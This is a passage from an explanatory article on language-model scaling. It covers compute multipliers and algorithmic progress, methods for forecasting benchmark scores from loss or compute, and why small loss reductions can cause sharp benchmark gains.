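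This gives the multiplier at one scale, but the multiplier can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define it as a function of compute, f(C), where the newer method needs only C/f(C) operations to match the loss the older method reaches with C. If the two methods' loss curves have the same irreducible loss and the same exponent, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the newer method's curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with compute.

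*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out another limitation of effective compute: it treats reaching an existing ability with less compute as equivalent to reaching a new one. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, shows the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The apparent multiplier of more than 30 leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first, and the method would not have produced a model much better than BERT.

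### Badly tuned baselines

A multiplier can be large because the newer method is good or because the researchers trained the older one badly. For example, researchers have claimed that various new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. They found that several of the earlier studies had used a baseline recipe taken from GPT-3, and that changing its learning rate alone made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

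Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the speedup shrinks with scale. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows, and with those rules three of the new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had tuned directly only up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for their largest models, so poor settings could explain their result. But Wen and colleagues' figure of 1.1 is for models trained at eight times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, while Qiu and colleagues trained theirs at about the compute-optimal ratio. The two studies therefore don't settle whether the gain lasts at larger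 scales.

Small compute multipliers correspond to tiny differences in loss. Under the refit, at a loss of 2.00, multiplying compute by 1.4 lowers the loss by about 0.011 nats, and multiplying by 1.1 lowers it by 0.003. Qiu and colleagues warn that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute, but their calculation leaves out the irreducible loss. With the irreducible loss included, a 2% fall from 2.00 is equivalent to about 2.5 times the compute under the published constants and 4 times under the refit.

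### How fast methods have improved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the first large-scale estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of news text. They then fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more over time, at a steady yearly rate. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the multiplier from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period.

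Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models, and they warned that the gains might depend on scale. Newer methods and larger runs tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The fit assumes every developer had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

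Later estimates are no more precise. Epoch AI's post collects several with central values between 3× and 20× per year, one of which has a range of 2× to 200×. The post's own best guess, which includes gains from post-training, is 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

A rate of 10 times a year would also imply that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, was about a million times as efficient. The two models are not so different in design, and the post's author finds it hard to believe that better algorithms account for the whole gap. He suggests that better training text and a few changes whose benefits grow with scale could also help explain it.

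### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing modern transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, which were standard before 2017 and process text one token at a time. All the models were very small, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats, which takes larger models. Reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap keeps widening as long as both trends hold.

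Most later improvements had little effect on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes made to transformers since 2017, and the resulting "retro" transformer had almost the same exponent as the modern one. Switching optimisers also made little difference.

Extending the curves to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimated a total multiplier of 3,360 over LSTMs:

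| Change | Multiplier in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress from new inventions came from developers using more compute with two of them. The total gain is far lower at small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9 times for all their tested changes together, or about 76 times after adding other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts models, data and tokenizers.

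The 3,360 figure is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, gives totals ranging from 485 to about 36,000. Epoch AI's post describes an earlier version of this extrapolation, over five orders of magnitude of compute, as heroic. The finding that the multiplier grows within the tested range is much more reliable than any figure for 2023.

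The multiplier's growth rate also depends on which older method serves as the reference. For a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to dense transformers. A yearly rate therefore means little unless the reference method is named.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that multiplying compute by a single measure of algorithm quality is the wrong model, but offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. If so, past progress is a weaker guide to how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

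### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better text from the effect of using text better. An experiment published in September 2026 separated the two. The experimenters chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered partly with a trained classifier. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, using the same tokenizer throughout and up to 10^19 operations per run.

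The experimenters scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and found the compute at which each newer recipe or training collection first matched the 2019 score. They could not compare the models by loss because a model does better on test text that resembles its training text, so changing the collection changes the loss on any fixed test set for reasons unrelated to general ability.

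Six years of better data were equivalent to 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes to 3.7 times. However, the choice of benchmark can bias these comparisons. The Pile, which contains many patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because those documents help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A coding benchmark might have ranked the collections differently.

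The result may not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from training only on carefully chosen text. A very large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same text repeatedly. Some changes to training recipes also help mainly at large scale, because they keep long runs stable, so they would make little difference in a run of 10^19 operations.

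### Why multipliers don't multiply

The gains from data (12.0 times) and recipes (3.7 times) did not multiply to 44 times when the experimenters changed both at once. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same with individual design changes. Multiplying the separate gains for all the changes between their LSTM and their modern transformer predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured 7.9-fold. For the four changes made to transformers since 2017, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain is 1.33. They suggest that removing one modern component from a transformer may do more damage than the component ever added, just as a modern car with a Model T engine would probably perform worse than a Model T because its other parts were not built for that engine. This would make the separate estimates too high.

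### One model, many multipliers

The choice of test text can change a multiplier several-fold even when the two models stay the same. The clearest example is Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), in which Magic, a startup that builds coding models, claims a large lead over the best open-weight base models. Magic trained its own models with up to about 10^24 operations, measured their bits per byte on held-out text and fitted a curve. It then worked out how much compute its method would need to match each rival, and divided the rival's training compute by that amount. These are the multipliers it reports over two of them, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from Nvidia:

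| Test text | Over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 47 |
| Research papers | 45 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 | 15 |

Against DeepSeek's model, the multiplier is nearly six times as large on computer science papers as on mathematics papers. Worked solutions have the highest multiplier in the table against one competing model and the lowest against the other. Magic says it favoured software engineering and AI research when it chose its training text, which would help explain the high figures for code and computer science. Magic also chose the tests, and the code in them includes its own codebase. The figures support a large gain on the kinds of text Magic cares about, but none of them can be used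 as a single overall multiplier between Magic's model and a competitor.

### Putting a multiplier into a forecast

A forecaster should therefore use a multiplier for the whole recipe, measured in one comparison on a named test set at the largest scale available. Magic reports that many changes that help tiny models don't help big ones, so a multiplier from small runs is best treated as a guess about the multiplier for a large run.

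A loss forecast changes little when the assumed compute multiplier is wrong. Suppose a developer has a model with a loss of 2.00 and plans a run with ten times the compute, using a new method that showed a multiplier of 3 in small experiments. If the multiplier holds, effective compute rises 30 times and the refit predicts a loss of 1.917. If the method gives no gain at that scale, the prediction is 1.938. A threefold error in the multiplier moves the forecast by only 0.02 nats. Estimates of compute from loss are much more sensitive, since an error of 0.02 nats in a measured loss at that level changes the estimate about threefold.

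## Converting predicted loss into a benchmark score

The GPT-4 report (2023) contained the first public forecast of a frontier model's abilities. It gave two predictions, both based on much smaller models. The first was GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI trained small models with the same method as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with an irreducible term to their losses. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very close to the actual final loss.

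The second prediction was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI used this formula:

−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. Here the small models had up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, because a small model may need an enormous number of attempts to solve a hard problem even once. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one OpenAI charted, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

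A correct forecast of the mean log pass rate does not determine the benchmark score. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same mean log pass rate as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but its average score is 50% instead of 30%. The GPT-4 report does not forecast the overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

People outside OpenAI had no smaller versions of GPT-4 to extrapolate from. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* reviews its author's earlier prediction that the model would score 79.4% on MMLU, which was based on a loss estimated from public scaling results. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

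### From loss to average error

The simplest way to turn a loss into a score is to fit a curve to models that have both. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured loss on ordinary web text and related it to the average error over 17 tasks:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are constants that set how far and how fast the error falls. Since e^L is the perplexity, the last term equals k × perplexity^(−γ). When loss falls in equal steps, each step reduces the error more than the one before. The formula doesn't make accuracy level off near 100%, so it suits models in the middle of the accuracy range.

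Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web datasets. They fitted one law to predict loss and another to convert the predicted loss into error. Together, the laws predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. That model took 20 times as much compute to train as all the models used for the fit combined.

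Fitting the second law took about 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for the first. The increase came from adding a model with 1.4 billion parameters, because larger models improve the error fit.

The one-point accuracy applies only to the average across tasks. Gadre and colleagues found individual tasks harder to predict, and averaging cancels some of the errors. They also kept only tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model beat random guessing by at least 10 points. This makes the fit possible but leaves out tasks that only large models can do. The relation holds among models trained on the same data, so a developer who changes the data needs to fit a new curve.

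Other researchers have adapted this approach. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, also start from pretraining loss, but they fit the second curve only to models that have begun to score above chance. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, deal with changes of dataset. If reducible loss follows a power law in compute on each of two datasets, compute drops out when the two laws are combined:

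L₂ − E₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ

where E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses and κ is the ratio of the two exponents. Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted one dataset's loss from another's at 20 times the compute used for fitting. The result is still a loss, so a forecaster needs a further step to reach a score.

### A ladder of small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) aim to predict scores on individual benchmarks. They predict "task loss", the model's loss on the text of the correct answers in bits per byte, rather than its loss on web text. To score the benchmark, they compute the model's loss on each answer option and count the option with the lowest loss as its choice.

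The first step is Chinchilla's formula with new constants for each benchmark. The second is an S-shaped curve, which Meta had already used to forecast a benchmark score for its Llama 3 models:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The constant a is negative. Accuracy approaches b when the loss is very low and b + a when it is very high. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is.

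The ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They then forecast the performance of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The whole ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the smaller target and 1.3% as much as the larger one. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute, respectively, as the largest run in the ladder.

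PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, makes a convenient example. The published constants for the first step are

L = 405.66/N^0.40 + 10.16/D^0.15 + 0.72

The smaller target has 6.89 billion parameters (N) and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens (D), to be exact. The parameter term is 0.047 and the token term is 0.131, so the predicted task loss is 0.898 bits per byte. The second step gives

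accuracy = 1.00 − 0.46 / (1 + e^(−5.03 × (0.898 − 0.96))) = 0.81

or 81%. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast for this model missed the real score by 0.8 points. For the larger target, the same constants give a loss of 0.883 and an accuracy less than one point higher, although training it took 2.4 times as much compute.

The table shows the forecast errors for all eight benchmarks, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a version that used loss on C4, a collection of web text, instead of task loss.

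| Benchmark | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | Web loss, 7B | Web loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
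| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The largest errors are on the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of school science questions. On ARC-Easy, the error began in the first step. The published constants predict a task loss of about 0.61 for the 7B model, which was 13% too high, so the real loss was about 0.53. Fitting the formula to small models gave an irreducible loss of 0.56, which was too high for the formula to predict the real loss at any model size.

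### Which loss to predict

Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss for general use, even though web loss had the lower average error for both targets. They give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, where task loss did better, because each has more than 10,000 questions. OpenBookQA has only 500, so a good forecast there may be luck. They also suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the benchmarks, which would not help with a new task in an unusual field. These arguments are reasonable, but eight benchmarks and two closely related targets are too few to settle the question. A forecaster can make both forecasts and treat a large disagreement between them as a warning.

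Task loss doesn't account for the probabilities of wrong answers. A model can give the correct answer a higher probability and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on wrong options.

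Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. Its measured value predicted accuracy better than measured task loss did, and it was about as easy to forecast from model size and training tokens. But its values fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in the forecast loss causes a large error in the predicted accuracy. The average error of the full forecast rose to about 5 points.

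A forecaster can check how predictable a benchmark is before building the large model. Bhagia and colleagues compared scores across the last ten checkpoints (saved copies) of their largest ladder model. Benchmarks whose task loss varied more between checkpoints tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target. Extra ladder compute also improves forecasts, and larger ladder models helped more than longer training did. Cutting the ladder to 0.1% of the 7B target's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

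The method works less well for the usual multiple-choice format, where the model sees all the options and answers with a letter. Small models score at chance in this format, and accuracy then rises abruptly, so the ladder contains almost no information about the second step. Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the curve to early checkpoints of the target models. The resulting MMLU forecasts were within half a point of the actual scores, but the checkpoints required about half of the 7B model's training compute and a quarter of the 13B model's.

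### Predicting accuracy from compute

The direct method leaves out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit a benchmark's accuracy to training compute with two constants:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α differ by benchmark. The formula resembles OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but it uses the logarithm of the average score rather than the average of the logarithms, so it predicts the score itself.

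For multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy after the same correction for guessing that Epoch AI uses in its index:

Q = (raw accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

Suppose that a model trained with 10^21 operations scores 40% on a four-option test and one trained with 10^22 scores 55%. After rescaling, these are 20% and 40%, and −log Q falls from 1.61 to 0.92. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies −log Q by 0.57, which makes α about 0.24. Extending this invented example in both directions gives the following scores:

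| Compute | −log Q | Q | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.83 | 6% | 29% |
| 10^21 | 1.61 | 20% | 40% |
| 10^22 | 0.92 | 40% | 55% |
| 10^23 | 0.52 | 59% | 70% |
| 10^24 | 0.30 | 74% | 81% |
| 10^25 | 0.17 | 84% | 88% |

Predicted accuracy follows an S-shaped path even though the formula is a simple power law. Predicted accuracy also approaches 100%, which is too high for a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Krajewski and colleagues give a version of the formula with a lower ceiling for such benchmarks.

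They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter throughout. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict benchmark scores for runs with up to about six times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, which contains science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems.

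A second version of the law handles other ratios of tokens to parameters:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is Chinchilla's formula without the irreducible loss term. Its average error was 0.9 points on the runs used for fitting and 1.8 points on larger runs and runs with the highest token ratio.

### Whether two steps are worse than one

Krajewski and colleagues also applied two-step methods to their own models. These are the average results:

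| Method | Forecast error (points) | Fit to smaller runs (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct power law with a bend | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

They attribute the difference to compounding errors. The first step gets the loss slightly wrong, and the second step amplifies the error by an amount that depends on the slope of the curve. With Bhagia and colleagues' constants, an error of 0.01 bits per byte at the midpoint changes predicted accuracy by 0.6 points on PIQA and 2.3 points on HellaSwag.

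Compounding may not fully explain the two-step curves' forecast error. On average they also fitted the smaller runs less closely than the direct power law did, so some of the error could come from a poor fit. The averages match the figures for five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't cover maths or code, and the forecasts extended over only a sixfold increase in compute.

Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result. When they combined their two formulas into one that predicted accuracy directly, the average error rose above 30 points. But they fitted the combined formula's seven constants to the final results of just 16 models, while Krajewski's law has two constants per benchmark and was fitted to many more runs. The two-step method also makes better use of a small set of models, because every checkpoint has both a loss and an accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues had about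 1,400 such pairs for fitting the S-curve.

The direct law therefore looks better for a developer with many runs and a modest gap to the planned model. Neither study compares the methods at the 80-fold to 200-fold gaps that Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict across.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct law only on dense models, before any post-training. They fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. It therefore can't forecast a benchmark on which every small model still scores at chance. The law also depends on the training text. When they trained models on C4 alone, it still fitted eight general benchmarks, but the models scored no better than chance on code and maths.

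### Using more attempts

For tasks with written answers, a forecaster can get more information from small models by letting them try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100. This measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits pass@k on GSM8K with a version of OpenAI's law that includes a floor:

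−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

All three constants depend on k, so the number of attempts affects how predictable the score is. For every k, replacing compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens gave a closer fit within the range of the data.

Krajewski and colleagues instead used a single formula to predict HumanEval scores from compute and the number of attempts per problem. They fitted it to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts per problem, and its average error on the remaining results was 2.8 points. However, a forecast for many attempts does not predict the score for a single attempt, which is what most published scores measure.

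### Forecasting during a training run

Once training has started, a forecaster can also use the language model's early results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuNeu, a small neural network that predicts later accuracy from these results without a fixed formula. NeuNeu takes the accuracies so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of test text, and it outputs a range of likely future accuracies. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets.

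NeuNeu used the first 20% of each new run to predict the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that predict accuracy from average loss. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, the S-curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of a familiar kind.

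Hu and colleagues expected the token probabilities to help because an average hides how the loss is distributed. Two models can have the same average loss while one predicts nearly every token moderately well and the other predicts some very well and others badly. To test this, they trained one version of the network with only the average probability and another with no loss information at all. They report separate results for ten benchmarks, which average out as follows:

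| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| S-curve with the true future loss | 3.6 |
| Network with early accuracies and average probability | 2.8 |
| Network with early accuracies only | 2.1 |
| Network with early accuracies and token probabilities | 1.8 |

Most of the improvement over the S-curves comes from the early accuracies, which the S-curves did not use. The token probabilities add a smaller gain, and the average probability makes the forecasts worse. The easiest way for a developer to improve the forecasts is to test the model on the target benchmark from the start of the run.

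NeuNeu's uncertainty ranges were also quite accurate. The range meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. None of the formulas above includes such a range, but a forecaster could add one by refitting the curve to random subsets of the runs.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use a different source of early information. They give the model a worked solution to a problem and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step, given the earlier ones. The method needs good solutions, but humans don't have to write them; in these experiments, other language models did.

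Patel and colleagues calculate ten statistics for each token, such as its loss and whether it was among the model's five most likely choices. Averaging each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, produces 80 "proxy metrics". To choose one for a benchmark, they fit each metric to the first half of the available checkpoints and keep the one that best predicts the second half.

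The method used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining run to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into the run. Its average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on web-text loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on five benchmarks, loss on three and compute on two. On ARC-Easy, the loss-based forecast was off by 0.1 points and the proxy forecast by 4.9. Because the 18-fold gap lies within a single run of one model, the experiment doesn't show that proxies from a small model can predict the score of a larger one.

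### Choosing a method

The errors below come from different models and benchmarks, so they show what each method has achieved and do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Increase in compute tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to average error (Gadre and colleagues) | A few small runs and one medium-sized one | 20 times the total used for fitting | Within 1 point, for a 17-task average |
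| Two-step ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | About 16 small runs with checkpoints | 80 to 200 times the largest run | About 4 points per benchmark |
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Many runs that score above chance | About 6 times the largest run | 2.0 points per benchmark |
| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | The first 20% of the run | 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points per benchmark |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Early checkpoints and worked solutions | 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points per benchmark |

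For a developer with a small budget and no large run under way, the ladder is the best-tested choice for predicting an individual multiple-choice benchmark. If an average over many tasks is enough, Gadre and colleagues' curve is simpler and probably more reliable. For a developer who already has dozens of runs with the same data and methods, the direct law is worth trying first, particularly if the next model will use less than ten times as much compute. For code and maths, pass rates over many attempts are a better quantity to fit, because loss on a single reference answer doesn't account for other correct solutions.

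After training begins, early accuracies help predict the benchmark score more than a better loss curve does. Proxy metrics are most useful when the benchmark is expensive to run or the model still scores at chance.

A developer's published loss isn't enough to use any of these methods properly, because the curve from loss to accuracy depends on the training data. A curve from another model family may still give a rough estimate, but the seven-point miss on GPT-4's MMLU score suggests that the margin of error should be wide.

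Loss forecasts are usually checked by leaving the largest runs out of the fit, and this check matters for benchmark scores too. Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that only a minority of task-level scaling laws extrapolate reliably. A close fit to small models is weak evidence that a law will do so. In Patel and colleagues' test on HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints with an R² above 0.9, yet the loss-based forecast missed the final score by 9 points, while the proxy forecast missed it by 0.3.

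## Why a small loss reduction can produce a large benchmark jump

Loss is an average over every token, while a benchmark score depends on the few tokens that make an answer right or wrong. Suppose the loss on 1% of tokens falls from 3.0 nats to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.025 nats, but the typical probability of the right token in that 1% rises from 5% to 61%. If a benchmark's answers depend on those tokens, its score could rise sharply. If the probability of every right token rose by a factor of 1.025 instead, the average loss would fall by the same amount, but benchmark scores would hardly change.

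Concentrated gains of this kind are one cause of jumps. Errors can also compound over many steps, an ability may need the loss to fall past a threshold, and a scoring rule may give no credit for a near miss. Several of these causes often apply to the same benchmark.

### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how sudden gains on individual skills could add up to a smooth loss curve. They suppose that a model learns many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that it either has a given one or doesn't. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss that remains after n skills comes from all the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives

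reducible loss ∝ n^(−α)

Each new skill affects so few tokens that the average loss over thousands of skills looks smooth. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for real models, doubling the number of skills lowers the reducible loss by less than 6%, so a small fall in loss could come with many new skills.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, a network must determine whether three particular positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles appear far more often than others. As the networks and datasets grew, the average loss fell smoothly, while individual puzzles went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of sizes. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built the data out of separate skills, so the result doesn't show that natural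 language has the same structure.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They attribute this gradual improvement to tokens that draw on several skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning with no separate skills might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run per size.

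"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters training on each one would adjust. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. On a log-log plot of group size against rank, the slope was −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the difference is within the uncertainty, which is at least 0.2.

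Later work supports the idea that models learn skills in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which tasks first reached 50% accuracy across 36 pairs of models and found an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's best score. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect only that hard tasks reach 50% late in every model.

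The theory predicts scaling exponents less accurately. It predicts that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for training text is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters is 0.348, so the theory predicts 0.26 for text, but the refit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which predicts equal exponents, but it does not present that model as a full account of scaling either.

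A skill can get worse while the average loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a task of choosing between two names. For example, after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the right choice is "Mary". Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 nats. Its accuracy on the task fell below chance during that period and then recovered.

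### Errors that compound

Many tasks require a series of correct steps. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds with probability p^n. On a task of 20 steps, a model that is 95% accurate per step succeeds 36% of the time, and one that is 98% accurate succeeds 67% of the time. The loss on a step is −ln p, so the same relation can be written as

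task success = e^(−n × loss per step)

The loss per step in this example falls by only 0.03 nats, but the exponent multiplies that by 20.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the relation around to give the longest task that a model can complete with success rate s:

number of steps = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (nats) | Success on 20 steps | Steps at 50% success |
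|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 36% | 14 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 67% | 34 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% | 693 |

Between the last two rows, the loss per step falls by 0.009 nats and the task length grows tenfold. The score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, while the score on a benchmark of 500-step tasks would rise from under 1% to 61%.

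To test this on real models, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, so most of the difference between them would not have shown up in a one-step test.

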